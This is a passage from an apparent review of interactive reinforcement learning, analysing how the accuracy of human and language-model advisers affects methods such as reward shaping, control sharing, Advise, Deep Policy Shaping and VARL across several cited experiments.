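Telling people that silence meant "bad" made little difference to the scores, but telling them that it meant "good" lowered them by 15 points on the first board and 42 on the second, almost to those of the simulated trainer. On the second board, that group still scored 17 points higher than with no trainer, but it had only 13 volunteers, so the difference could be due to chance.

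Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people naturally use silence as approval, and that instructions about it only interfere. Another possible explanation is the wording of the instructions. The "silence means good" group was told to press the "bad" key whenever Pac-Man could have done better, and the "correct" key only when they were sure he had taken the best action. The other group was told to approve of anything reasonably good. People who follow the first set of instructions will mark second-best moves as bad, much as the simulated trainer did.

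In a separate test, the researchers kept the labels from the open-ended instructions and changed only how the learner interpreted silence. Treating silence as approval improved learning on both boards, and it worked better even with volunteers who had been told that silence meant "bad".

That result may have more to do with the videos than with people. The recorded moves were much better than random ones, and labeling every move as good worked significantly better than labeling every move as bad. Treating silence as approval therefore partly amounted to copying the researchers' play. A learner that starts out moving at random would, under the same rule, count many of its own blunders as approved.

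### Judging actions or suggesting them

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* reports a trial that measured trainers' accuracy. Twenty students with no machine learning experience each trained an agent on mountain car, a task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. Ten judged the agent's last action, and ten suggested whether it should push left or right next. They had about half a second per step to press a key. A judgement raised or lowered the reward by one point, and the agent always carried out a suggestion.

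The researchers chose this task because they knew an optimal policy for it, which is to push in the direction the car is already moving. They counted a suggestion as accurate if it matched this rule, and a judgement as accurate if the student was right about whether the agent's action matched it. They had explained the solution to all the students beforehand, so the trial measured how well people advise when they already know the answer.

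In Bignold and colleagues' later paper, suggestions were accurate 94.87% of the time on average and were given on 47.3% of steps, while judgements were accurate 48.47% of the time and were given on 26.9% of steps. The difference in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance, even with ten people in each group. The difference in how often people gave advice is less certain (p = 0.11).

The researchers think that slow reactions explain most of the gap in accuracy. The best direction usually stays the same from one step to the next, so a suggestion that arrives a step late is probably still correct. But an untrained agent moves almost at random, so a late judgement is applied to a different action. The errors fit this explanation, since wrong suggestions were concentrated near the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes, while wrong judgements showed no clear pattern.

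People can judge much more accurately when they don't have to react to every step. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts who compared recorded behaviours of a simulated robot chose wrongly 12.8% of the time with a standard interface and 10.8% with a new one. The pause after each move may also have helped the Pac-Man volunteers.

### What 48% accuracy would do to each method

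An accuracy of 48% does not by itself show whether the labels help or mislead, because the students favored approval, with "right" making up 66% of their labels on average. If the agent took the best action on 45% of steps, someone who pressed "right" at random 66% of the time would also be accurate on about 48% of steps, even though their labels would contain no information.

But if the agent took the best action on only a third of the steps, the same two averages would mean that the students approved of 72% of the best actions and 63% of the others. A "right" label would then be weak evidence that an action was the best one, multiplying the odds by about 1.14. A designer therefore needs to know separately how often a trainer approves of good actions and of bad ones, because overall accuracy combines the two.

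If errors are equally likely for good and bad actions, 48.47% accuracy is very slightly worse than no information. With reward shaping and labels worth one point, the best action receives an average penalty of 0.03 points and every other action an average bonus of 0.03. These averages are tiny next to the one-point penalty for each step, so most of the harm comes from noise in individual labels. A bias towards approval is a separate problem, and one student approved of every action. Each "right" label exactly cancels the step penalty, so an agent that gets constant approval has no incentive to climb the hill quickly.

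With control sharing, an agent that stores only the latest label for each of three actions would choose the best one about 32% of the time while the trainer is in control, slightly less often than if it chose at random. It is unlikely to build up much speed, so it learns little about the goal until the trainer's influence fades. Action biasing lets the Q-values overrule a bad label sooner if labels are worth few points, but has the same problem if they are worth many.

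Advise would almost ignore such a trainer if it were set to the trainer's true accuracy. After 100 labels for one action, chance alone typically leaves one kind of label about ten ahead of the other. But if Advise were set to an accuracy of 0.7, as in the Pac-Man experiment, it would turn that lead into odds of nearly 5,000 to 1 for a conclusion that is no more reliable than a coin toss.

If action advice is 95% accurate and the mistakes are spread evenly over the other two actions, one suggestion favours the named action over either alternative by 37 to 1. All four methods should benefit from a trainer this accurate, although an agent that stores the few mistakes and always obeys them can still fail. For a task like mountain car, asking people for suggestions instead of judgements may therefore matter more than the choice of method.

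### Human trainers in recent studies

Recent studies that combine human feedback with a task's reward have mostly tested reward shaping. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 untrained people to guide neural-network agents in a bowling game, a treasure hunt in a maze, and a game of hide-and-seek. The trainers moved a mouse over a scale from bad to good while the agent played, and the program added their ratings to the reward. To allow for slow reactions, it matched each rating to what the agent was doing two seconds earlier in bowling and one second earlier in the other games.

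After ten minutes of guidance, the agents' success rate in the two maze games was up to 30% higher than that of the same algorithm without a trainer. In bowling, the advantage was slight. The study did not measure the accuracy of the ratings, but trainers who scored higher on a set of cognitive tests produced better agents. (The paper gives this correlation as 7.522, which is impossible, since a correlation cannot exceed 1.)

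Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined the same 50 people's ratings and found that one person could rate nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. They think trainers first reward an agent for trying and later expect it to succeed. Their program therefore compares only ratings from the same five seconds, and treats ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale as equal. It uses these comparisons to train a model of each person's preferences, which guides the agent after the person has left.

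With the 15 trainers who had the highest test scores, this worked better than predicting the ratings directly in all three games. With all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than direct prediction in the treasure hunt. A second version, in which the 50 models vote on which behaviour is better, did best with both groups, and in the two maze games it also outperformed a reward designed by experts. The 15 people with the lowest test scores made up 30% of the group, and their models supplied 29% to 30% of the winning votes, so those models matched the majority about as often as the others did.

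Two studies of brain signals come closer to comparing a known accuracy with a no-advice baseline. Both used recordings of 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes in an earlier experiment. A program estimated from each recording the probability that the person had noticed an error, and turned this estimate into a reward for a simulated robot arm. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025), the program was right 70% to 90% of the time for most people. Late in training, the arm completed its task in 39% of attempts with this feedback and never without it.

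Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, then varied the weight of the feedback. The arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without feedback, 37% at a weight of 0.3, 26% at 0.4 and 14% at 0.5. At 0.5, it moved so cautiously that it had fewer collisions but rarely finished the task. The results varied widely between attempts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. In the earlier study, the highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best. A weight that helps in one task can therefore reduce success in another, even with signals from the same people.

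The accuracy of 70% to 90% also measures something different from the trainer accuracy C. It measures how well the program recognised people's reactions to the robot they were watching, not whether the simulated arm had just made a good move. Kim, Shin and Jang fed the recordings to the program in sequence and do not explain how they matched each recorded reaction to the arm's latest action. If they did not match them, the feedback contained little information about which actions were good, and the gains must have another cause.

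## Do neural-network learners and language-model advisers change the picture?

Most of the learners compared so far store advice separately for each state. Larger tasks need a neural network, which uses the features of a state to predict whether an action is right, even in states nobody has labelled. One wrong label can then affect predictions for many states, but correct labels for similar states can also cancel it out. Language models can replace the human adviser. They can comment on every step at little cost, but they tend to repeat their mistakes. The older results mostly hold in both cases. Labels with near-chance accuracy still bring no reliable gain, and a learner that always obeys a poor adviser still does worse than one without advice.

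### How a network spreads and averages labels

Suppose a trainer with an accuracy of 0.8 labels the same action once in each of 25 nearly identical situations, and that action is right in all of them. A table that stores each situation separately will have about five states whose only label is wrong. A network that treats the situations as one can average all 25 labels, and the majority will almost always be right. But if the trainer misjudges the whole group, the network extends the mistake to similar situations that have no label. Averaging can also turn correct labels into bad advice if the right action changes within the group, as it did when Liang and Cruz's program reused advice across similar states.

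*Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, 2021) adapted Advise to neural networks as Deep Policy Shaping. Their longer paper, *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, gives the details. The label counts in Advise are of little use for a robot arm because it almost never returns to exactly the same state. Deep Policy Shaping instead uses a network that takes in the state and outputs, for each action, an estimate y of the probability that the action is optimal.

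A network trained simply to reproduce the labels would learn the trainer's mistakes too. Deep Policy Shaping instead treats the correct answer as hidden and adjusts y to make the observed labels likely. The probability of a "right" label is

yC + (1 − y)(1 − C)

and for a "wrong" label, C and 1 − C change places. At C = 1, this is ordinary training on the labels. At C = 0.5, the probability is one half whatever y is, so the labels teach the network nothing. In between, each label counts for less. When the network is undecided, one label moves its estimate a fifth as strongly at C = 0.6 as at C = 1. When it is already 99% sure that an action is right, a contradicting label at C = 0.75 has only about a fiftieth of the effect it would have in ordinary training. Isolated mistakes therefore do little damage, but a network that has become sure of something false is just as slow to change.

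This training rule differs from counting labels because, if it runs for long enough, the estimate depends on the share of "right" labels, not their number. At C = 0.8, a single "right" label could eventually push y to 1, whereas Advise would stop at 0.8. Wei and colleagues reduce such overconfidence by training several output layers on a shared base. They also confine the estimates to a band around 0.5 whose width halves every 23,000 to 230,000 steps, depending on the setting. Once the band runs from 0.25 to 0.75, the feedback can favour one action over another by at most three to one.

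The program multiplies these estimates by the learner's own action probabilities, so the method is a form of policy shaping. The learner is a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of a table. Wei and colleagues compared it with a plain DQN and with DQN-TAMER, a neural-network method derived from TAMER+RL. DQN-TAMER combines predicted feedback with the Q-values when choosing an action and gives the feedback less weight over time, which makes it close to action biasing.

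The task was to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to a target. The arm had five actions and earned a reward only when it was almost touching the target. A previously trained DQN acted as the trainer, approving any action whose Q-value was within 2.5% of the best. It labelled one in ten of the first 10,000 steps, about 1,000 in all, and the program flipped some of the labels at random. The table shows the change in the area under the learning curve compared with the plain DQN. "Average" is the mean over 100 random settings of each method, and "best" is the best of ten settings.

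| Feedback accuracy | Deep Policy Shaping, average | DQN-TAMER, average | Deep Policy Shaping, best | DQN-TAMER, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +16% | +5% | +35% | +25% |
| 0.75 | +4% | +1% | +15% | +1% |
| 0.6 | −2% | −6% | +6% | +11% |

The averages are the better guide for anyone using human feedback, which is too expensive to spend on testing settings. On average, at an accuracy of 0.6, DQN-TAMER did significantly worse than the plain DQN, while Deep Policy Shaping did only slightly worse, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.70). Policy shaping therefore coped better with inaccurate feedback here, as it had in the small games.

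The "best" columns overstate both methods' advantage over the plain DQN, which did not get ten attempts. In those columns, DQN-TAMER also gained more from labels that were 60% accurate than from labels that were 75% accurate, probably because of luck in the choice of settings.

The comparison has the same weakness as the 2013 one, because Deep Policy Shaping always received the true accuracy, while DQN-TAMER used the same range of fading schedules at every accuracy. Wei and colleagues left tests with a wrong assumed accuracy to future work. The program also flipped labels independently of the state, which produces the errors a network averages out most easily. A trainer who always misjudged one region of the arm's movement would be a harder test.

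Other neural-network studies have used learners with no task reward, so there is no baseline of performance without advice for them to fall below. *CANDERE-COACH*, for example, trains a classifier to detect and discard suspicious labels. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), agents learned from reward models of decreasing accuracy. Their performance often held up surprisingly well, but a simulated swimmer was much more sensitive to the noise than a hopping or a running robot. Three runs per noise level are weak evidence about any single task, but the results suggest that tolerance of errors depends on the task as well as the method.

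### Following a language model at every step

Asking a language model the same question again is a poor way to correct its mistakes. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, point out that repeated calls tend to repeat the same error instead of giving independent answers. These errors resemble those of a trainer who always misjudges the same state.

Two small versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, served as advisers on two simulated navigation tasks. The learners had some training beforehand, then played 60 episodes, and each result is an average over 20 runs. One learner asked for advice at almost every step and always followed it, which is control sharing with a weight that stays at 1. With the smaller model, it averaged 0.056 on the first task and 0.054 on the second, compared with 0.093 and 0.124 without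 advice. With the larger model, it did hardly better, averaging 0.057 and 0.061. In both tasks, the model's poor suggestions overrode a policy that was already improving.

Another learner asked for advice only when it predicted that the answer would help enough to justify the call. With the smaller model, it made about 75 calls on the first task instead of 3,400, and its score rose to 0.122. On the second task, it did no better than without advice. Choosing when to ask probably mattered little, since a learner that made the same number of calls at the start did about as well. The benefit came from a small amount of early advice. By the end of a longer run of 500 episodes, the advantage over no advice was no longer significant.

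Shihab and colleagues did not report how often the models were right, so these scores cannot be matched to levels of accuracy. In a separate test, they replaced half of the model's valid answers with plausible wrong actions. A filter let the learner follow a suggestion only if the learner's own value estimates rated the action close to the best. The filter accepted about 65% of the correct suggestions and 48% of the corrupted ones.

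Switching the filter off raised the reward slightly on both tasks, by 0.022 ± 0.022 and 0.026 ± 0.015, apparently because the correct advice it rejected would have helped more than the bad advice it blocked would have hurt. On the first task, no strictness setting reliably improved the reward as the share of corrupted answers varied from zero to 100%. The learner asked for advice only about once per episode, so wrong answers could do little harm and this test could hardly show much benefit from a filter. The filter also depends on value estimates that are least reliable early in training, when advice is most useful.

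### Advice programs with missing skills

Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, avoid repeated calls to a language model by having it write an advice program. The model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, writes rules such as "if the key is directly ahead, pick it up", and the program then suggests an action at every step. They watched each program play and described its failures to the model, which rewrote the rules. The program for an empty room needed no corrections, while the one for the longest task needed about six.

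Some programs that saw only the agent's limited view still failed. Some alternated between the same few actions without getting anywhere, and others followed a closed path around the room. Kadkol and Wong could not trace these failures to a single rule, so they built advisers with controlled faults. They started from a program that could see the whole room and solved the task perfectly. The task was to fetch a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box in the next room. The program divided this task into eight skills. Kadkol and Wong made 15 faulty advisers by replacing one or two skills, drawn from five of the eight, with random actions.

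Kadkol and Wong combined control sharing, at a low and fading weight, with two ways of preparing the Q-network beforehand. At first, the agent followed the adviser on a quarter of its steps, moved randomly on another quarter and otherwise chose actions using its own Q-values. The adviser's share fell to 2.5% over the first fifth of training.

One way to use an adviser is to train the network on the adviser's successful episodes, so that it starts by rating the adviser's actions highly. With faulty advisers, agents trained this way began well, but their reward fell to almost zero between 500,000 and a million steps. By two million steps, agents whose adviser lacked one skill had recovered to a reward of between 0.4 and 0.7. An agent whose adviser was faulty at both picking up the key and finding the box had reached only about 0.2.

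The other method, value warmstart, estimates how promising each situation is for an agent that imitates the adviser, then gives every action in that situation the same starting value. The agent learns that holding the key is good without learning to copy the moves that led to it. These agents started near zero and didn't collapse. Most of those with one missing skill reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps.

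Both kinds of agent used the same rule for following advice during training, so the collapse must come from how the network started. When advice is stored as preferences between actions, the network has to unlearn whatever is wrong. Value warmstart stores only a rating of the state, which by Wiewiora's equivalence is roughly potential-based shaping. Bad ratings could therefore delay learning but would not change the best policy, as Hounwanou and colleagues proved for language-model scores.

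Which skill the adviser lacked mattered more than how many it lacked. An adviser that acted randomly when it should have picked up the key or opened the door still earned about 0.88 by itself, because a random action in front of a door soon opens it. An adviser that could not find the box earned about 0.2, and its agent took almost all of training to catch up with the others. Among pairs of faults, being unable to reach the door or find the box slowed the agent most, leaving it at about 0.6.

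No agent finished below the no-advice baseline, but that baseline, a DQN without advice, stayed near zero throughout, so the advised agents could hardly have done worse. Random actions are also a milder fault than the loops the researchers had observed, because an agent moving at random eventually leaves a corner, while a faulty rule gives the same wrong suggestion on every visit. In an earlier test with handwritten programs, the worst program could not put its steps in order and might try the door before fetching the key. The agent prepared with it levelled off near 0.1, while agents with better programs kept improving.

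### A gate that does not filter

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so it can advise a robot from a camera picture. *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5 in this way. Its method, VARL, occasionally sends the model a batch of the learner's recent experiences and asks what the learner should have done in each. The learner then shifts its policy towards the suggested actions for the first 30,000 steps of training, out of a maximum of 500,000 in most tasks. VARL doesn't change the task's reward or the rule for updating the Q-values.

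A gate switches a suggestion off when the learner's Q-values already favour the suggested action and leaves it on when they disagree, which is the opposite of how the filter that Shihab and colleagues tested works. The gate is meant to stop the policy from becoming too certain too early. It cannot protect the learner from bad advice, because a wrong suggestion stays active for as long as the Q-values contradict it.

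The weight λ on the suggestions determines how much harm this could do. Suppose the model suggests the worse of two actions. If we ignore the exploration term and weight the state equally in both parts of the training rule, the policy settles on the suggested action with probability λ divided by the difference between the two Q-values, capped at 1. At λ = 10, the value used for all tasks, the learner would always take the worse action until the difference exceeded 10 points, and would still take it half the time at a difference of 20. Although the paper calls VARL policy shaping, it is therefore closest to action biasing, with suggestions that have a fixed weight and then stop abruptly.

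VARL learned faster than the same learner without advice in simulated manipulation and navigation, and a real robot arm using it learned to push a cube to a target in 30,000 to 50,000 interactions. In three simulated tasks, VARL matched or beat two methods that turn a model's judgements into rewards, while asking a model about 1,500 examples instead of 250,000 or more.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the method does not rely on accurate suggestions, but they never tested it with deliberately wrong ones or measured how often GPT-5 was right. On one drawer-opening task, they varied the weight given to the advice and the step at which it ends. A weight of 50 worked best and 100 was noticeably worse, while the end point made little difference. Their claim that the advice leaves the best policy unchanged is more convincing, because the advice never enters the reward. The learner also has most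 of training left to correct its mistakes, if it keeps exploring.

### Advisers that state their uncertainty

A program can use an adviser's stated certainty instead of estimating the adviser's accuracy. In Dagenais and David (2025), *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, an adviser rates squares on a map from −2 to +2, and each rating has an uncertainty u between 0 and 1. The program splits the remaining 1 − u between belief b that the square is good and disbelief d. Before training begins, it combines these three values with the agent's probability of moving to that square.

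The formula for combining them looks unlike Advise, but it simplifies to the same operation. It multiplies the odds of the move by

(b + u)/(d + u)

For a rating of +2, b is 1 − u and d is zero, so the factor is 1/u. An uncertainty of 0.5 doubles the odds, as Advise would with one "right" label and an assumed accuracy of 0.67. In general, a +2 rating with uncertainty u corresponds to an assumed accuracy of 1/(1 + u), so the method is policy shaping in which the adviser supplies the accuracy. A rating of −2 with no uncertainty reduces the move's probability to zero. If that rating were wrong, the agent would never discover the mistake because it would never try the move.

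The test used a frozen lake of 12 by 12 squares, a fifth of which were holes. Reaching the goal earned one point, and falling into a hole ended the episode with no points. An agent without advice collected an average of 698 points over 10,000 episodes. The table shows the averages with advice from a program that had access to the map and from one of the researchers, who also knew it.

| Stated uncertainty | Implied accuracy of a +2 rating | Program, all squares | Program, holes and goal | Person, 10% of squares | Person, 5% of squares |
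|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

Dagenais and David found no significant difference from the unadvised agent at an uncertainty of 0.6 or above, so the one lower score, 524, may be due to chance. They conclude that even uncertain guidance helps, but they varied only the stated uncertainty, while the advisers kept rating a map they knew. The falling scores therefore show what an agent loses by trusting good advice too little, but not what happens when an adviser is wrong, or even confidently wrong, as many of the people who sorted objects by colour seem to have been.

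A language model's uncertainty can come from its own output. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to advise an agent that had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. They ran the model several times with some of its connections randomly switched off and averaged the resulting action probabilities. The more evenly these were spread over the actions, the higher the uncertainty H. The agent then acted according to

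(1 − H) × adviser's probabilities + H × agent's probabilities

They call this policy shaping, but it is control sharing with a weight that depends on the adviser's confidence in each state, because adding the two sets of probabilities is the same as following the adviser with probability 1 − H, where H is the adviser's uncertainty, and the agent's own policy otherwise. In one example, the averaged model wrongly told the agent to turn right, but its uncertainty was 67%, so the agent would follow it only a third of the time. In another, a single run of the model recommended walking into a wall, and its uncertainty was only 23%, so the agent would follow it about three-quarters of the time.

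With this method, the area under the learning curve was 4,319, compared with 938 for an agent without advice. Averaging runs of the model added less than 2% over using a single run, which gave 4,240, and each version had only one random seed. Steadily fading the adviser's influence to zero gave 2,978. Fading protects a learner from a bad adviser, but this adviser had matched the correct action 90% of the time in its final evaluation, and the agent never learned to do well by itself. The highest-scoring agent could still consult its adviser at the end of training, so its score does not show how much it had learned.

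Shoaeinaeini and Harrison did not vary the adviser's accuracy, but they did check whether it was uncertain when it was wrong. Its uncertainty exceeded 50% for about 80% of its wrong suggestions. The agent would follow the other 20% at least half the time. On a smaller grid, the adviser was more accurate, at 93%, yet the agent did slightly worse, which they attribute to the adviser's greater overconfidence.
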